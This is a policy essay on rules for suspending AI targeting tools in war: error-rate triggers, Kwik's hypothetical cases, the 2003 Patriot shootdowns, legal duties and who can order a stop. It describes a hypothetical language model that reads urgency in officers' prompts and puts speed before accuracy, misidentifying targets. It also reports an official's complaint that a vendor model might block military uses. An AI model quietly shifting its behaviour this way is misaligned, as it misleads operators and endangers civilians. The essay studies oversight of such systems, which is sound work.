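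Regulators divide accidents by flights or miles, but war has no equally stable measure of exposure. Suppose a tool leads to civilian harm in 1% of strikes in open country and 5% of strikes in cities. If a tenth of the strikes are in cities one month and four-fifths the next, the overall rate rises from 1.4% to 4.2%, although the tool has not got worse. Reviewers can partly correct for this by comparing similar strikes, but some combinations of place, target and weapon will have too few.

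An airliner crash is always a failure, whereas a strike is meant to destroy something and often to kill, and even some civilian deaths can be lawful. The number of deaths alone therefore cannot be the rule for when to stop using the tool. Wrong identifications and far more deaths than estimated are better evidence of a fault.

Finally, a grounded aircraft is safe, but a war continues after a targeting tool is suspended. Suppose commanders using the tool would strike 1,000 targets and get 8% wrong, while without it they would strike 300 and get 12% wrong. Suspension would make each strike more likely to hit a wrong target, yet the number of wrong targets would fall from 80 to 36. It would also leave many real military targets standing, and some of them might be used to kill soldiers or civilians. A force at war rarely has a comparison group, as clinical trials do, to show what would have happened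 otherwise.

### What carries over to targeting tools

Commanders can stop a particular use of a system before they know the full cause of an error. After Minab, Central Command could have held back strikes based on equally old records before an inquiry was finished. It needed only a good reason to think those records might have the same fault.

A force can also borrow statistical methods from these fields. If it reviews a tool every week for a year, using an ordinary 5% test for a rise in errors on all the data accumulated so far, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tool has not changed. If it tests each week's data separately, the chance is 93%. After several false alarms, commanders would probably start to ignore the alarms. Setting the number of tests and the threshold for an alarm in advance reduces this problem, although a new enemy tactic may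 still justify an unscheduled test.

A data monitoring committee works because its members see the outcomes and have no stake in the product. A force could get similar independence without a civilian regulator by giving a similar role to people outside the command that uses the tool. They could at least make a recommendation that the commander had to answer in writing. In aviation, the inspector general similarly recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet.

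The burden of proof can also shift to those who want the system back in use. Waymo has to show that it has corrected the fault before its cars return to California's freeways. A vendor or command could face the same requirement for a targeting tool, and missing logs could count against the tool's return. Otherwise, the people with the most to lose from a suspension could end it by withholding evidence.

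## What should trigger suspension

A trigger is a finding or event that requires suspension or re-testing under a rule set in advance. Without one, the decision falls mid-campaign to people who rely on the tool and may have approved the strikes in question. The ICRC's phrase, "issues affecting reliability, compliance, or safety", does not specify how much evidence is enough. The U.S. Senate bill that Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 is a little more specific. Before deploying AI that supports lethal targeting, the Pentagon would need procedures for turning the system off and a statement of "the circumstances requiring such actions", though it could choose those circumstances itself.

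The table compares five possible triggers.

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single grave event | A strike on a school | Fast, and needs no statistics | Depends on luck as well as on the tool |
| An error rate above a limit | Nine wrong targets in 200 strikes | Helps to tell a bad tool from bad luck | Slow, and misses errors that nobody discovers |
| A change in the system or its use | A new language model, or a move from desert to city | Can work before anyone is hurt | Misses faults that were there from the start |
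| New knowledge about an unchanged system | Engineers learn that the tone of a question affects the answer | Covers faults that testing missed | Someone has to collect and compare reports |
| Loss of the ability to review | Missing logs, or outputs nobody can trace | Needs no proof of an error | Can have innocent causes |

A force needs several triggers for suspension, because a serious problem may set off only one. For example, a tool's error rate may still be below the limit after a strike on a school, and a tool with missing logs may have no known errors.

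### A limit on the error rate

Suppose a force accepts a tool on the understanding that 2% of the strikes it leads to will hit the wrong target. Reviewers examine 200 strikes and must suspend the tool if they find nine or more errors. A tool with a 2% error rate would produce four errors on average, but sometimes more by chance.

If errors are rare and independent of each other, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution. When the average number of errors is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* errors is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. The chance of nine or more errors is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities for zero to eight.

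| True error rate | Share of errors discovered | Average number found | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 4 | 2% |
| 6% | All | 12 | 84% |
| 6% | Half | 6 | 15% |

The rule works well if reviewers find every error but badly if they find only half. Since official counts often miss civilian harm, the last row is probably closer to real life. If reviewers knew they were finding half the errors, they could lower the limit to six. They would then suspend a sound tool about 2% of the time and the bad one 55% of the time. To suspend the bad tool 84% of the time again, they would have to keep the limit at nine and review 400 strikes.

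Repeating the check raises the risk of suspending a sound tool. A campaign of 13,000 strikes, the size of Operation Epic Fury, contains 65 batches of 200. A sound tool with a 2% chance of suspension in each batch has about a 75% chance of being suspended at least once during the campaign. Raising the limit to 12 errors would cut that chance to about 6%. If reviewers found every error, the bad tool would then reach the limit in 54% of batches and would have a 79% chance of reaching it within two batches.

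Errors may also come in clusters, because one outdated record can put several buildings on the target list. If errors always came in pairs, the original rule would suspend the sound tool 5% of the time instead of 2%, and the bad tool 71% of the time instead of 84%. Reviewers can reduce this problem by counting each outdated record as one error, though they should still count every building when they measure harm.

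Delay in reviewing strikes may matter more than the exact limit that triggers suspension. Epic Fury averaged about 340 targets a day. If reviewers needed a week to judge a strike, the force would hit nearly 2,400 more targets in the meantime. At a 6% error rate, about 140 of those would be wrong.

The force also has to choose an acceptable error rate. One possible benchmark comes from a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, which would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The defence secretary could waive the ban only if the system's error rate was no higher than a human operator's. A similar limit for decision-support tools would be reasonable, but at the same error rate, ten times as many strikes would still hit ten times as many wrong targets. US forces reportedly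 selected 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, ten times what they could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security.

### A change in the system or its use

Under most existing rules, a change in a system or its use triggers a new review. The ICRC says that states must update a legal review whenever they use an AI-DSS in a new way or modify it so that its function or effects change. According to Kwik, Australia reviews weapons again when they are adapted or modified, and Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability.

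The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Kwik quotes, was broader. It required a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differed substantially from those already approved. The Trump administration has since updated the directive, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The 2023 list could apply to decision-support tools almost unchanged. A move from desert to city, or an enemy's new decoys, would then require re-testing even if the software had not changed.

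Changes inside a large platform can be hard to see from outside. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven. Just Security reports that forces using those workflows had used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Anthropic's Claude had also been used in Maven. Reviewers therefore need to know which model produced an output as well as which platform displayed it.

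The rule is harder to apply to systems that keep learning while in use, because their internal settings shift a little at a time and no single moment clearly calls for a new review. Some analysts worry that the legal review of such a system could become invalid as soon as a force uses it. Kwik thinks this concern is often overstated, because small adjustments to individual settings do not fundamentally alter how the software behaves. A practical rule would be based on the system's behaviour. For example, a force could run the system on the same 500 archived cases every week and suspend it if more than an agreed number of answers changed.

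### New knowledge about an unchanged system

A tool can become unacceptable without changing at all, because people learn something about it. Kwik gives two hypothetical cases.

In the Drone case, a pattern in local clothing leads autonomous drones to kill civilians. The drones stay in use for a month, probably because each platoon commander takes the errors for isolated accidents. The error occurs only when the pattern appears at a specific angle, and testers missed it when they checked the drones on typical regional dress.

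In the Targeting Adviser case, officers analyse targets with a chat-based AI-DSS built on a language model. The system was reliable in testing and in earlier deployments, but this time the officers are under pressure and phrase their questions urgently without realising it. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and it misidentifies targets. After a month, a non-governmental organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians. The engineers are shocked to learn that the model could infer urgency from a prompt and change its answers.

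Neither system had changed. The drones' software had always contained the fault, and the language model had always been able to pick up urgency. Rules that require a new review after a modification would not have applied to either system, and freezing the software to prevent it from learning in use would not have helped. Kwik calls what happened an "epistemic transformation", a change in what people know about a system, as opposed to a factual change in the system or its surroundings.

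Nobody would have thought to list the tone of officers' questions as a condition of use before learning that it mattered. A rule about changes would therefore have covered the Targeting Adviser only if it were broad enough to count officers working under heavy pressure as a new condition. A Belgian rule that Kwik cites comes closer to what is needed, because it requires the armed forces to re-evaluate a weapon if relevant new information becomes available after the legal review. Kwik mentions it as a rule about the development stage, but read literally it would cover both of his cases.

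Deciding when scattered reports amount to knowledge is difficult, and a limit on the error rate may not help. Suppose reviewers find four wrong targets in 200 strikes, as they would expect from a sound tool with a 2% error rate. All four victims wore clothing with a pattern that one in 20 civilians in the district wears. If errors fell evenly on all civilians, the chance that all four would wear it would be 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Reviewers who look for shared features after the event will sometimes find meaningless ones, but even if they had checked 100 features, the chance of a match this strong would be at most about one in 1,600. A good rule would therefore require action when several errors share an unusual feature, whatever the overall error rate.

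Commanders also have to decide how widely to apply the new knowledge. In the Drone case, Kwik accepts three different responses:

- Commander A stops using the drones.
- Commander B gathers more surveillance and uses them only where there are no local civilians.
- Commander C uses them only for defence, against enemy counterattacks in places without local civilians.

Commander D, by contrast, allows their use as long as nobody nearby is visibly wearing distinctive clothing. This restriction happens to match the real cause, but Kwik considers it unreasonable because Commander D could not have known the cause from the reports, which established only that the victims were local civilians. Kwik's rule is to act on the broadest plausible explanation until better evidence supports a narrower one.

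Kwik thinks suspending the Targeting Adviser would probably be the only appropriate immediate response, because nobody could identify the cause of the problem quickly. If engineers did find the cause, the force could switch the system back on and tell officers to avoid certain words. Kwik prefers to retire it and test it extensively, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger, enthusiasm or desperation, and a list of forbidden words would not prevent that. This argument is persuasive for target identification, but a force might reasonably keep the same model for a task in which a mistake would be harmless.

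### Loss of the ability to review

Suppose reviewers can trace 150 of 200 strikes to a system output and find that three of those 150 hit wrong targets. The error rate appears to be 2%. If another ten of the 50 untraceable strikes hit wrong targets, the true rate across all 200 is 6.5%. The untraceable strikes may well have a higher error rate than the rest, because an overloaded network could lose logs and deliver old data.

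It would be better to set a separate limit for untraceable strikes than to count each one as an error, as the strictest rule would. If each one counted toward the nine-error rule, a broken server could shut down a sound tool. A separate limit could, for example, suspend the tool when more than 5% of strikes are untraceable and let use resume once logging works again. It would also remove an incentive to lose evidence, since a command that kept poor records would lose the tool sooner.

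Logs are not enough if nobody has time to read them. Just Security warns that the growing volume of AI-enabled operations may strain after-action reviews, for which the Trump administration has cut resources. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds. The Senate committee wants that office to make sure AI systems work under realistic conditions. A force with a growing backlog of unreviewed strikes is losing the ability to review them. It could slow its operations to a pace its reviewers can match, or have them check a random sample.

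### The proposal for a civilian stop rule

In a July 2026 article in Foreign Policy In Focus, the political analyst Brian Hudson called on Congress to create a "civilian stop rule". Once there was credible evidence that civilians had suffered grave harm, the military would temporarily stop using an AI tool in "comparable missions", even if nobody had proved that the tool was at fault. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and how the strike was approved, and the government would publicly explain what part the tool had played.

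Hudson accepts that better data and faster analysis could in principle make attacks more precise. But precision also depends on how old the data are, what the system treats as suspicious and whether people have time to question the result. If the data are bad, a faster system applies them to more targets before anyone notices. This is a good reason to suspend the system soon after an error in shared data is found, rather than waiting until the error has killed many people.

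Hudson argues that having a person approve each strike does not solve the problem. Someone who sees only a final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgement. Still, a unit that catches most planted errors in exercises has a better claim to keep its tool than one that catches few.

The argument also rests on IHL, which requires forces to verify targets and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. Hudson sees the stop rule as reinforcing these duties. However, the duty to cancel applies to a particular attack, so it supports suspending a tool only if the tool's other recommendations probably share the fault. That is plausible if the cause was an outdated database, but not if a missile's fins failed.

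Hudson's last premise is that responsibility is too easy to pass to someone else. Palantir can say it only supplies the platform, the Pentagon can say software only supports decisions, and an operator can say the data arrived already ranked. Meanwhile, bereaved families wait, as they have in Minab. This premise strongly supports an independent review and a public explanation, but it does not by itself support a suspension, because a force could explain one strike while using the tool for others.

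Hudson compares the rule to an "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its engineers have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new features until they have fixed the problem, but they normally keep the service running. A closer military equivalent would be to stop adding functions, users and missions to the tool while letting existing users carry on. That would be a useful first step after a worrying but inconclusive event, though it is much weaker than Hudson's proposal.

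The proposal does not define "grave". Two of the three strikes in which the United States acknowledged civilian casualties in 2025 would have met a threshold of ten civilian deaths, including the attack on the port of Ras Isa. If commanders knew that people worked at the port and attacked it anyway, suspending a targeting tool would not address that decision. The trigger should therefore be grave harm that the force did not expect, such as a strike on a school it mistook for a barracks, or a death toll far above the estimate. Harm that commanders expected and accepted needs a legal inquiry instead.

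Congress had not adopted anything like this rule when Just Security reviewed the main proposals in July. Several would create logs or incident reports, but none of the Senate bills covered reviews or investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm.

### The case for a commander's discretion

Kwik's drone example partly supports leaving the decision to commanders. Three commanders responded to the same fault in different ways, all of them acceptable, and nobody writing a rule in peacetime could have known which response would suit a particular platoon. This is a strong argument against prescribing a single response, but it does not show that a commander should be free to do nothing.

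A second premise is that commanders know what depends on the tool. Kwik recommends retiring the Targeting Adviser, but a footnote leaves room for a reasonable commander's judgement, particularly about how critical the system is to the operation. A unit about to be overrun may have good reason to keep using a doubtful tool for another hour. But local knowledge can be too narrow. In the Drone case, each commander knew the local situation but missed the pattern across platoons. In the Targeting Adviser case, the pressure that led officers to write urgent questions probably also kept them from checking earlier strikes.

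The law gives this view some support. It judges commanders by whether they acted reasonably and in good faith on the information they had, and it allows them some latitude in combat. But states can give their own forces stricter instructions than the law requires, as they routinely do in rules of engagement, and a stop rule would be another such instruction.

The remaining premise concerns the kind of war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired US Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful against an opponent such as China. The Pentagon's 2022 civilian-protection plan states that it can scale to both kinds of conflict. Deptula is right that a pause could do more damage in a larger war, but a faulty tool is also more dangerous in a faster one. At 340 strikes a day and a 6%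 error rate, each day's delay in suspending the tool means about 20 more wrong targets.

A rule could combine the two approaches by requiring a stop unless a commander records a reason to continue, but exceptions could become routine. There is a similar dispute over waivers in the Senate's bills on autonomous weapons. The arms-control scholar Michael Klare told Responsible Statecraft that the exceptions in two of the bills were "very strict", but conceded that the Pentagon would find a way around Congress if it was determined to. John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, would rather have Congress vote to allow a system than let the president waive a ban. Congress could not vote on every suspension during a campaign. An exception that expired after, say, 72 hours would be more practical, because someone would have to give a new reason to continue every three days.

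### Lives lost without the tool

Opponents of automatic stops can argue that suspending a tool may kill more civilians than it saves. Whether this is true depends partly on how many targets the force would strike without the tool. If it would strike far fewer, it will usually strike fewer wrong ones too. But suppose the force has to destroy 100 rocket launchers firing at a city. If it gets 4% of targets wrong with the tool and 7% without it, suspension means three more wrong targets, and more rockets fired at the city if the work takes longer.

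There is little public evidence that targeting tools save civilians. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the military introduced the system there in December 2017, but this does not prove that Maven caused the rise, because the pace of strikes or the rules for them might also have changed.

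The same investigation describes a case in which people might have been safer without the tool. During the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven's correct detection of a vehicle led to the deaths of two civilians.

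A narrow suspension preserves much of a tool's benefit. The ICRC notes that an AI-DSS could also track civilian populations or recognise emblems that mark protected people and buildings. A force could stop a tool from nominating targets but keep functions like these running. If the only known fault was in records of fixed buildings, it could also keep using the tool against launchers that analysts had just seen firing.

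### Staged incidents

An enemy that knew about a stop rule might try to trigger it with a false report. Just Security notes that AI makes it easier to produce convincing fake images, audio and video, so a photograph of a destroyed school should not be enough by itself to suspend a system. The force could require a match with one of its own strikes and at least one independent source, such as a satellite image or a hospital record. The check has to be quick, or it will defeat the purpose of the rule.

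Errors caused by physical decoys still count against the tool. Holding back strikes on launchers until analysts can recognise the decoys is sensible, and it should not be seen as a victory for the enemy. Narrow suspensions also help, because an enemy would gain little from staging an incident that stopped one function in one district for two days.

### Automatic stops and under-reporting

People may report fewer errors if each report brings them closer to losing a tool they depend on. Even a moderate drop in reporting could defeat the rule. Under the limit of nine errors in 200 strikes, the tool with a 6% error rate has a 62% chance of being suspended if reviewers discover 80% of its errors. If fear of the rule halves that share to 40%, the chance falls to about 6%.

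Protecting people who report errors helps, but some may still stay silent because they want to keep the tool. A force should not base the count only on what a unit reports about itself. Outside reviewers can check a random sample of the unit's strikes and look for reports from relatives and charities. The rule could also be more lenient if a unit reports an error before outsiders find it. A prompt report might lead to a restriction and a re-test, while a concealed error would lead to a full suspension.

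### What one event can prove

A single error is weak evidence about a tool's reliability. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a tool has an error rate of 6% rather than 2%. They check one strike at random and find that it hit the wrong target. This result is three times as likely with the worse tool, so the chance that they have that tool rises to 25%. A severe error is even weaker evidence if reviewers hear about it because of its severity. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, a sound tool with a 2% error rate would lead to about 260 strikes on the wrong target, and at least one of them would probably kill many people.

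A trigger based on a single event suits tools that identify targets better than tools that recommend plans. There is a clear answer to whether a building was a school, but often not to whether another plan would have worked better. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation.

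A 25% chance that a tool is seriously faulty is too low to justify scrapping it but high enough to justify holding back similar strikes for two days while engineers look for the cause. The cause will usually be more informative than the number of deaths. It may be an outdated record that resembles thousands of other entries, or a typing error that could not affect any other target.

### Triggers based on near misses

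A force could also count near misses towards a trigger. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's text would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to Just Security, few of the Senate proposals specifically require monitoring of civilian harm or of failures in how people use the system, such as relying on it too much. Near misses could help with monitoring how people use the system if the repository recorded who caught each error and how.

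Counting near misses, the wrong recommendations that operators catch, can also improve a rate limit. Suppose operators catch 60% of a tool's wrong recommendations. Over 200 strikes, a sound tool makes ten wrong recommendations on average, of which operators catch six and approve four. A bad tool makes 30, of which they catch 18 and approve 12. If the force sets the limit at 18 wrong recommendations per 200 strikes, caught or approved, a sound tool reaches it about 1% of the time and a bad tool about 99% of the time.

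Counting near misses helps more when reviewers overlook wrong strikes. If they discover only half of the 12 wrong strikes but have records of all 18 near misses, they will count 24 wrong recommendations on average. The chance of suspending the bad tool is then about 91%, compared with 15% under the rule that counts only wrong strikes. Near misses are easier to find because they leave a record inside the force, while the evidence of a wrong strike may lie under a collapsed building in enemy territory.

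The method depends on operators recording why they rejected a recommendation, and on someone checking whether they were right. It can also be dangerously misleading if operators become complacent, because they then catch fewer errors, and near misses fall while wrong strikes rise. A force that saw only the falling count might think the tool had improved. Forces should therefore keep planting errors in exercises to measure what share operators catch, and should investigate any sudden drop in near misses.

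## What suspension covers and who can order it

A trigger establishes that a force has to stop something, but not how much. After the flour-store strike, a commander could call off the next attack on the same street, or the defence ministry could switch off the software in every headquarters. The table lists these two options, three between them, and the further step of retiring the tool permanently.

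| Measure | Example after the flour-store strike | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one attack | The commander calls off a strike on a second warehouse | The doubt concerns one target | The tool keeps nominating others |
| Restrict a use | The tool may no longer nominate warehouses | The errors share a type of target, a place or a data source | Fails if the fault is wider than the known errors |
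| Require extra checks | Analysts need a recent image and a second source | A feasible check would catch the error | Hurried staff may skip it |
| Return to an earlier version | Engineers restore last month's model | The errors began with an update | Does nothing about bad data |
| Suspend everywhere | No unit may use the tool until it meets stated conditions | Nobody knows how far the fault reaches | Units also lose the functions that work |
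| Retire | The force withdraws the tool for good | No repair is likely to make it reliable enough | The force needs a replacement or a slower pace |

Returning to an earlier version is quick, but it would fix few of the errors described so far. For example, it would not have corrected the label on the Minab school, because the label was older than Maven. It also brings back faults that engineers have since corrected, including security holes. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the vendor may no longer offer the earlier version.

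A force can combine these measures and change them as it learns more. It might suspend all strikes on buildings on the first day, find on the third that only one district's records are out of date, and restrict the tool in that district alone. Starting with a broad suspension is safer because it slows work for only a few days if the fault turns out to be small, while a narrow one can lead to deaths if the fault is large.

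### Matching the measure to what is known

In Kwik's drone case, a clothing pattern leads drones to kill civilians. Three of the four commanders stop using the drones near any local civilians. The fourth, Commander D, keeps using them unless someone nearby is visibly wearing distinctive clothing.

Commander D's rule fails because it protects civilians only if one guess about the cause is right. Suppose the reports fit four explanations equally well: clothing, the tools farmers carry, families walking in a line, and the height of children. D's rule would prevent the errors under only one of these explanations, while the other three commanders' rules would work under all four because they depend only on what the reports had established, that the victims were local civilians.

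Commander B's rule relied on extra surveillance to find places without local civilians. It works only if the surveillance can recognise civilians, so it would fail if the surveillance drones ran the same faulty software. A force that adds a check in response to a fault should make sure the check doesn't share that fault.

Kwik adds that commanders have to act even if their own drones have never made a mistake, because all the drones run the same algorithm. One platoon's drones may have avoided the error only because nobody has yet walked past at an angle that causes it. The institution that approved the drones could also bar them from regions where such clothing is common, but Kwik expects that decision to take longer than the month in which the deaths occurred. Junior commanders therefore need the power to restrict a tool without waiting for headquarters.

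### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A restriction can also fail because it acts on the wrong part of a system. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

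The board found faults in both the software and the way people used it. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had, so an aircraft could also meet them. The battery had no working link to its headquarters and had not loaded one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

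After the shootdown, Patriot crews reportedly kept their launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing by itself. But some batteries left the automatic engagement mode on. On 2 April, a battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Headquarters reportedly told the crew to bring the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible attack. The automatic mode was still on, so the system fired, destroying an American F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

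If this account is right, someone lifted the restriction by giving a routine order without realising it would have that effect. The restriction also left the causes in place, since the software could still mistake an aircraft for a missile. Switching off the automatic mode and requiring a separate order to fire would have been more reliable.

Switching the Patriots off altogether would have been hard to justify, because Iraq was firing real missiles at coalition troops. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had done well against these missiles, but also that they were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real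 ones.

The task force concluded that Patriot had operated too automatically for these conditions and that crews had learned to trust the software. It wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays, and training.

### Whether the law already requires suspension

A force that knows its tool is faulty may already have a legal duty to stop using it. The argument rests mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Wolf considers the article's rule on verifying targets likely to be part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

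The argument's first premise is that the duty of constant care applies to "military operations", a wider term than "attacks". Running a targeting system continuously is plausibly part of an operation. If so, leaving a known fault in place could breach the duty before anyone plans a particular strike.

The next premise is that planners must do everything feasible to verify targets, where "feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances. Wolf argues that this duty also applies when a force chooses how to classify people and objects, whether through soldiers on the spot, analysts working from data, or an AI-DSS that does part of the job. If a force knows that the AI-DSS is faulty and has a better method available, it would fail to take a feasible precaution by choosing the AI-DSS.

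The third premise concerns knowledge. Kwik treats acting against foreseeable risks as part of a commander's duty of precaution, so the commander's duty to respond to a hidden fault begins when reports make that fault foreseeable.

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. On this argument, the duty extends from one attack to many. If a database lists a dozen schools as barracks, every pending strike that relies on it is in doubt.

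The counterargument is that these duties apply to attacks, not tools. The second paragraph of Article 57, which contains the duties to verify and to cancel, begins "With respect to attacks", and its verification rule applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". A commander could keep a tool that is wrong half the time without breaking any rule, as long as people properly verified every target before striking it. A 6% error rate also doesn't make it apparent that any particular target is civilian, since each one is still 94% likely to be right. Lawyers also disagree about whether constant care imposes any duty beyond the specific precautions. Kwik concedes that the proposed framework for repeated assessment is not binding law, particularly on restrictive readings.

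The reply is correct about tools, but it leaves commanders less freedom than it seems to. Suppose a tool nominates 100 warehouses, and the commander learns that about 30 are wrong but has only enough drone time to check 20. The commander is not allowed to attack the other 80 based on the tool's nominations alone, so unless there is another adequate way to verify them, the effect for those 80 is the same as suspending the tool.

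The law probably requires some restriction or extra check whenever a known fault could put civilians on the target list. If no adequate check is feasible, it requires a halt to the affected use. A duty to switch the tool off for supply planning, or to retire it, is much harder to find.

A legal duty also does little if the people who decide on attacks never learn of the fault. A vendor's engineer might discover in May that the model misreads urgent questions, while a commander who has never heard of the problem approves targets until August. A written stop rule can prevent this by requiring anyone who learns of the fault to tell someone with the power to act.

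### Who can give the order

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including missiles that attack only the target an operator has selected. The 2023 version requires these weapons to have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Software that only suggests targets is generally not a weapon system, so this requirement generally does not apply to it.

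Congress has strengthened oversight of the directive without filling this gap. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive to the defence committees, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A recommendation tool outside the directive needs no waiver, so it would not appear in those reports.

A broader US rule does cover decision support. Under the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, all its AI must be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles require this ability but do not name anyone who must use it. What counts as unintended is also open to argument. If Maven nominated the Minab school because a database listed a naval facility there, someone could say that the software behaved as intended.

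In practice, the power to stop a tool is spread across several people.

| Who | What they can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | One recommendation | Has no control over the next one |
| Commander of an attack | The attack, and their own unit's reliance on the tool | May not know about errors elsewhere |
| Regional command | Use throughout a campaign | Depends on the tool and may have ordered the strikes |
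| Official who authorises software on a network | The software's permission to run | Judges mainly cybersecurity, not wrong targets |
| Defence secretary or president | Use in all forces | Far from the evidence |
| Vendor | Updates and support, and sometimes access | Has its own commercial interests |

The official who authorises software for a military network can already order a system off it if the security risk becomes too great, without having to prove that an attacker has broken in. This is an underused model for suspending decision-support systems. A force could give someone a similar power to suspend a system when the risk of wrong targets becomes too great.

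It could also make permission to use a tool temporary. CSET advises commanders to specify when, where and in what context they authorise a decision-support system, and to prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions change. At present, use continues until someone decides to stop it. If the authorisation for a district expired every two weeks, someone would have to decide whether to renew it.

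NATO's 2021 principles closely resemble the American one, requiring the ability to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO commanders could stop using the alliance's own version of Maven, acquired in 2025, but the alliance has no power to switch off a system that belongs to a member.

Britain's main directive on military AI, JSP 936 (2024), applies across defence, not only to weapons. It requires the major defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. British military aviation offers a clearer model for suspension. There, a named "duty holder" is personally responsible for the risk to life from flying an aircraft and must halt routine flights if that risk becomes intolerable. The system is meant to protect aircrew and bystanders, not people in a building the aircraft bombs. Still, a duty holder for an AI-DSS would have to know its error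 rate and could not later claim that someone else was responsible for stopping it.

### The US defence bill for 2027

The House version of the annual defence bill would have extended Pentagon policy to decision support. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, explicitly including target development and the choice of weapons. That wording is broad enough to include Maven. But guidelines can let commanders alone decide whether to stop using a system, and Foreign Policy In Focus notes that the measure would not automatically pause a system after a devastating strike.

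The subcommittee's draft also favoured speed. The House Armed Services Committee listed a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" alongside the programme for reporting AI incidents. Fast deployment can help safety if it gets a corrected model to users within days, but it can also send a faulty model to every command before anyone has reviewed its first strikes.

*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December 2026. Negotiators often change or drop a committee's proposals, so the earlier wording is evidence of what the committee wanted rather than of what the Pentagon will have to do. The research title of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes sections on the operational test office's annual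 reports and on a testing and evaluation repository. Better test records could give commanders a reason to suspend a tool, but the authority to order the suspension would have to come from elsewhere.

### What makes stopping hard

A targeting tool often shares a platform with many other functions, which may include tracking friendly troops, moving fuel and warning units of incoming drones. If the platform has only one switch, turning off a faulty target-nomination function also removes the map that aircrews use to avoid bombing their own side. Developers can avoid this by building separate switches for each function, region and data source, but they have to do so before a crisis.

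When several tools share data, a force may turn off one and feel safer while the others go on using the same false record. If the fault is in the data, the force should suspend use of those records in every program.

Losing the tool also shows how far manual skills have declined. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar sells the software, so he has reason to make the gap look large. If his figures are right, 50 planners working by hand could prepare about 70 strikes a day. Keeping up Operation Epic Fury's average of 340 would take nearly 240 planners, and many of them would need recent practice.

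A force without those planners has to strike fewer targets if it suspends the tool. Commanders may accept that in a campaign they can slow down, but they will find it much harder to accept when missiles are falling on their own cities. A stop rule that doesn't account for this will probably be broken in the first week. Regular exercises without the tool would help maintain skills and show commanders how many targets a day they can manage safely.

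Dependence on vendors can make a tool hard to stop or to keep. Tech Policy Press describes fears that the Pentagon might rent missile defences by subscription, which could let contractors shut them off or restrict them for arbitrary reasons. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that Claude, a language model, might unexpectedly block certain uses. A force that suspends a tool for safety reasons chooses when to do so and can prepare, but if a vendor withdraws the tool, commanders may lose it in the middle of an operation.

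### The removal of Claude from Maven

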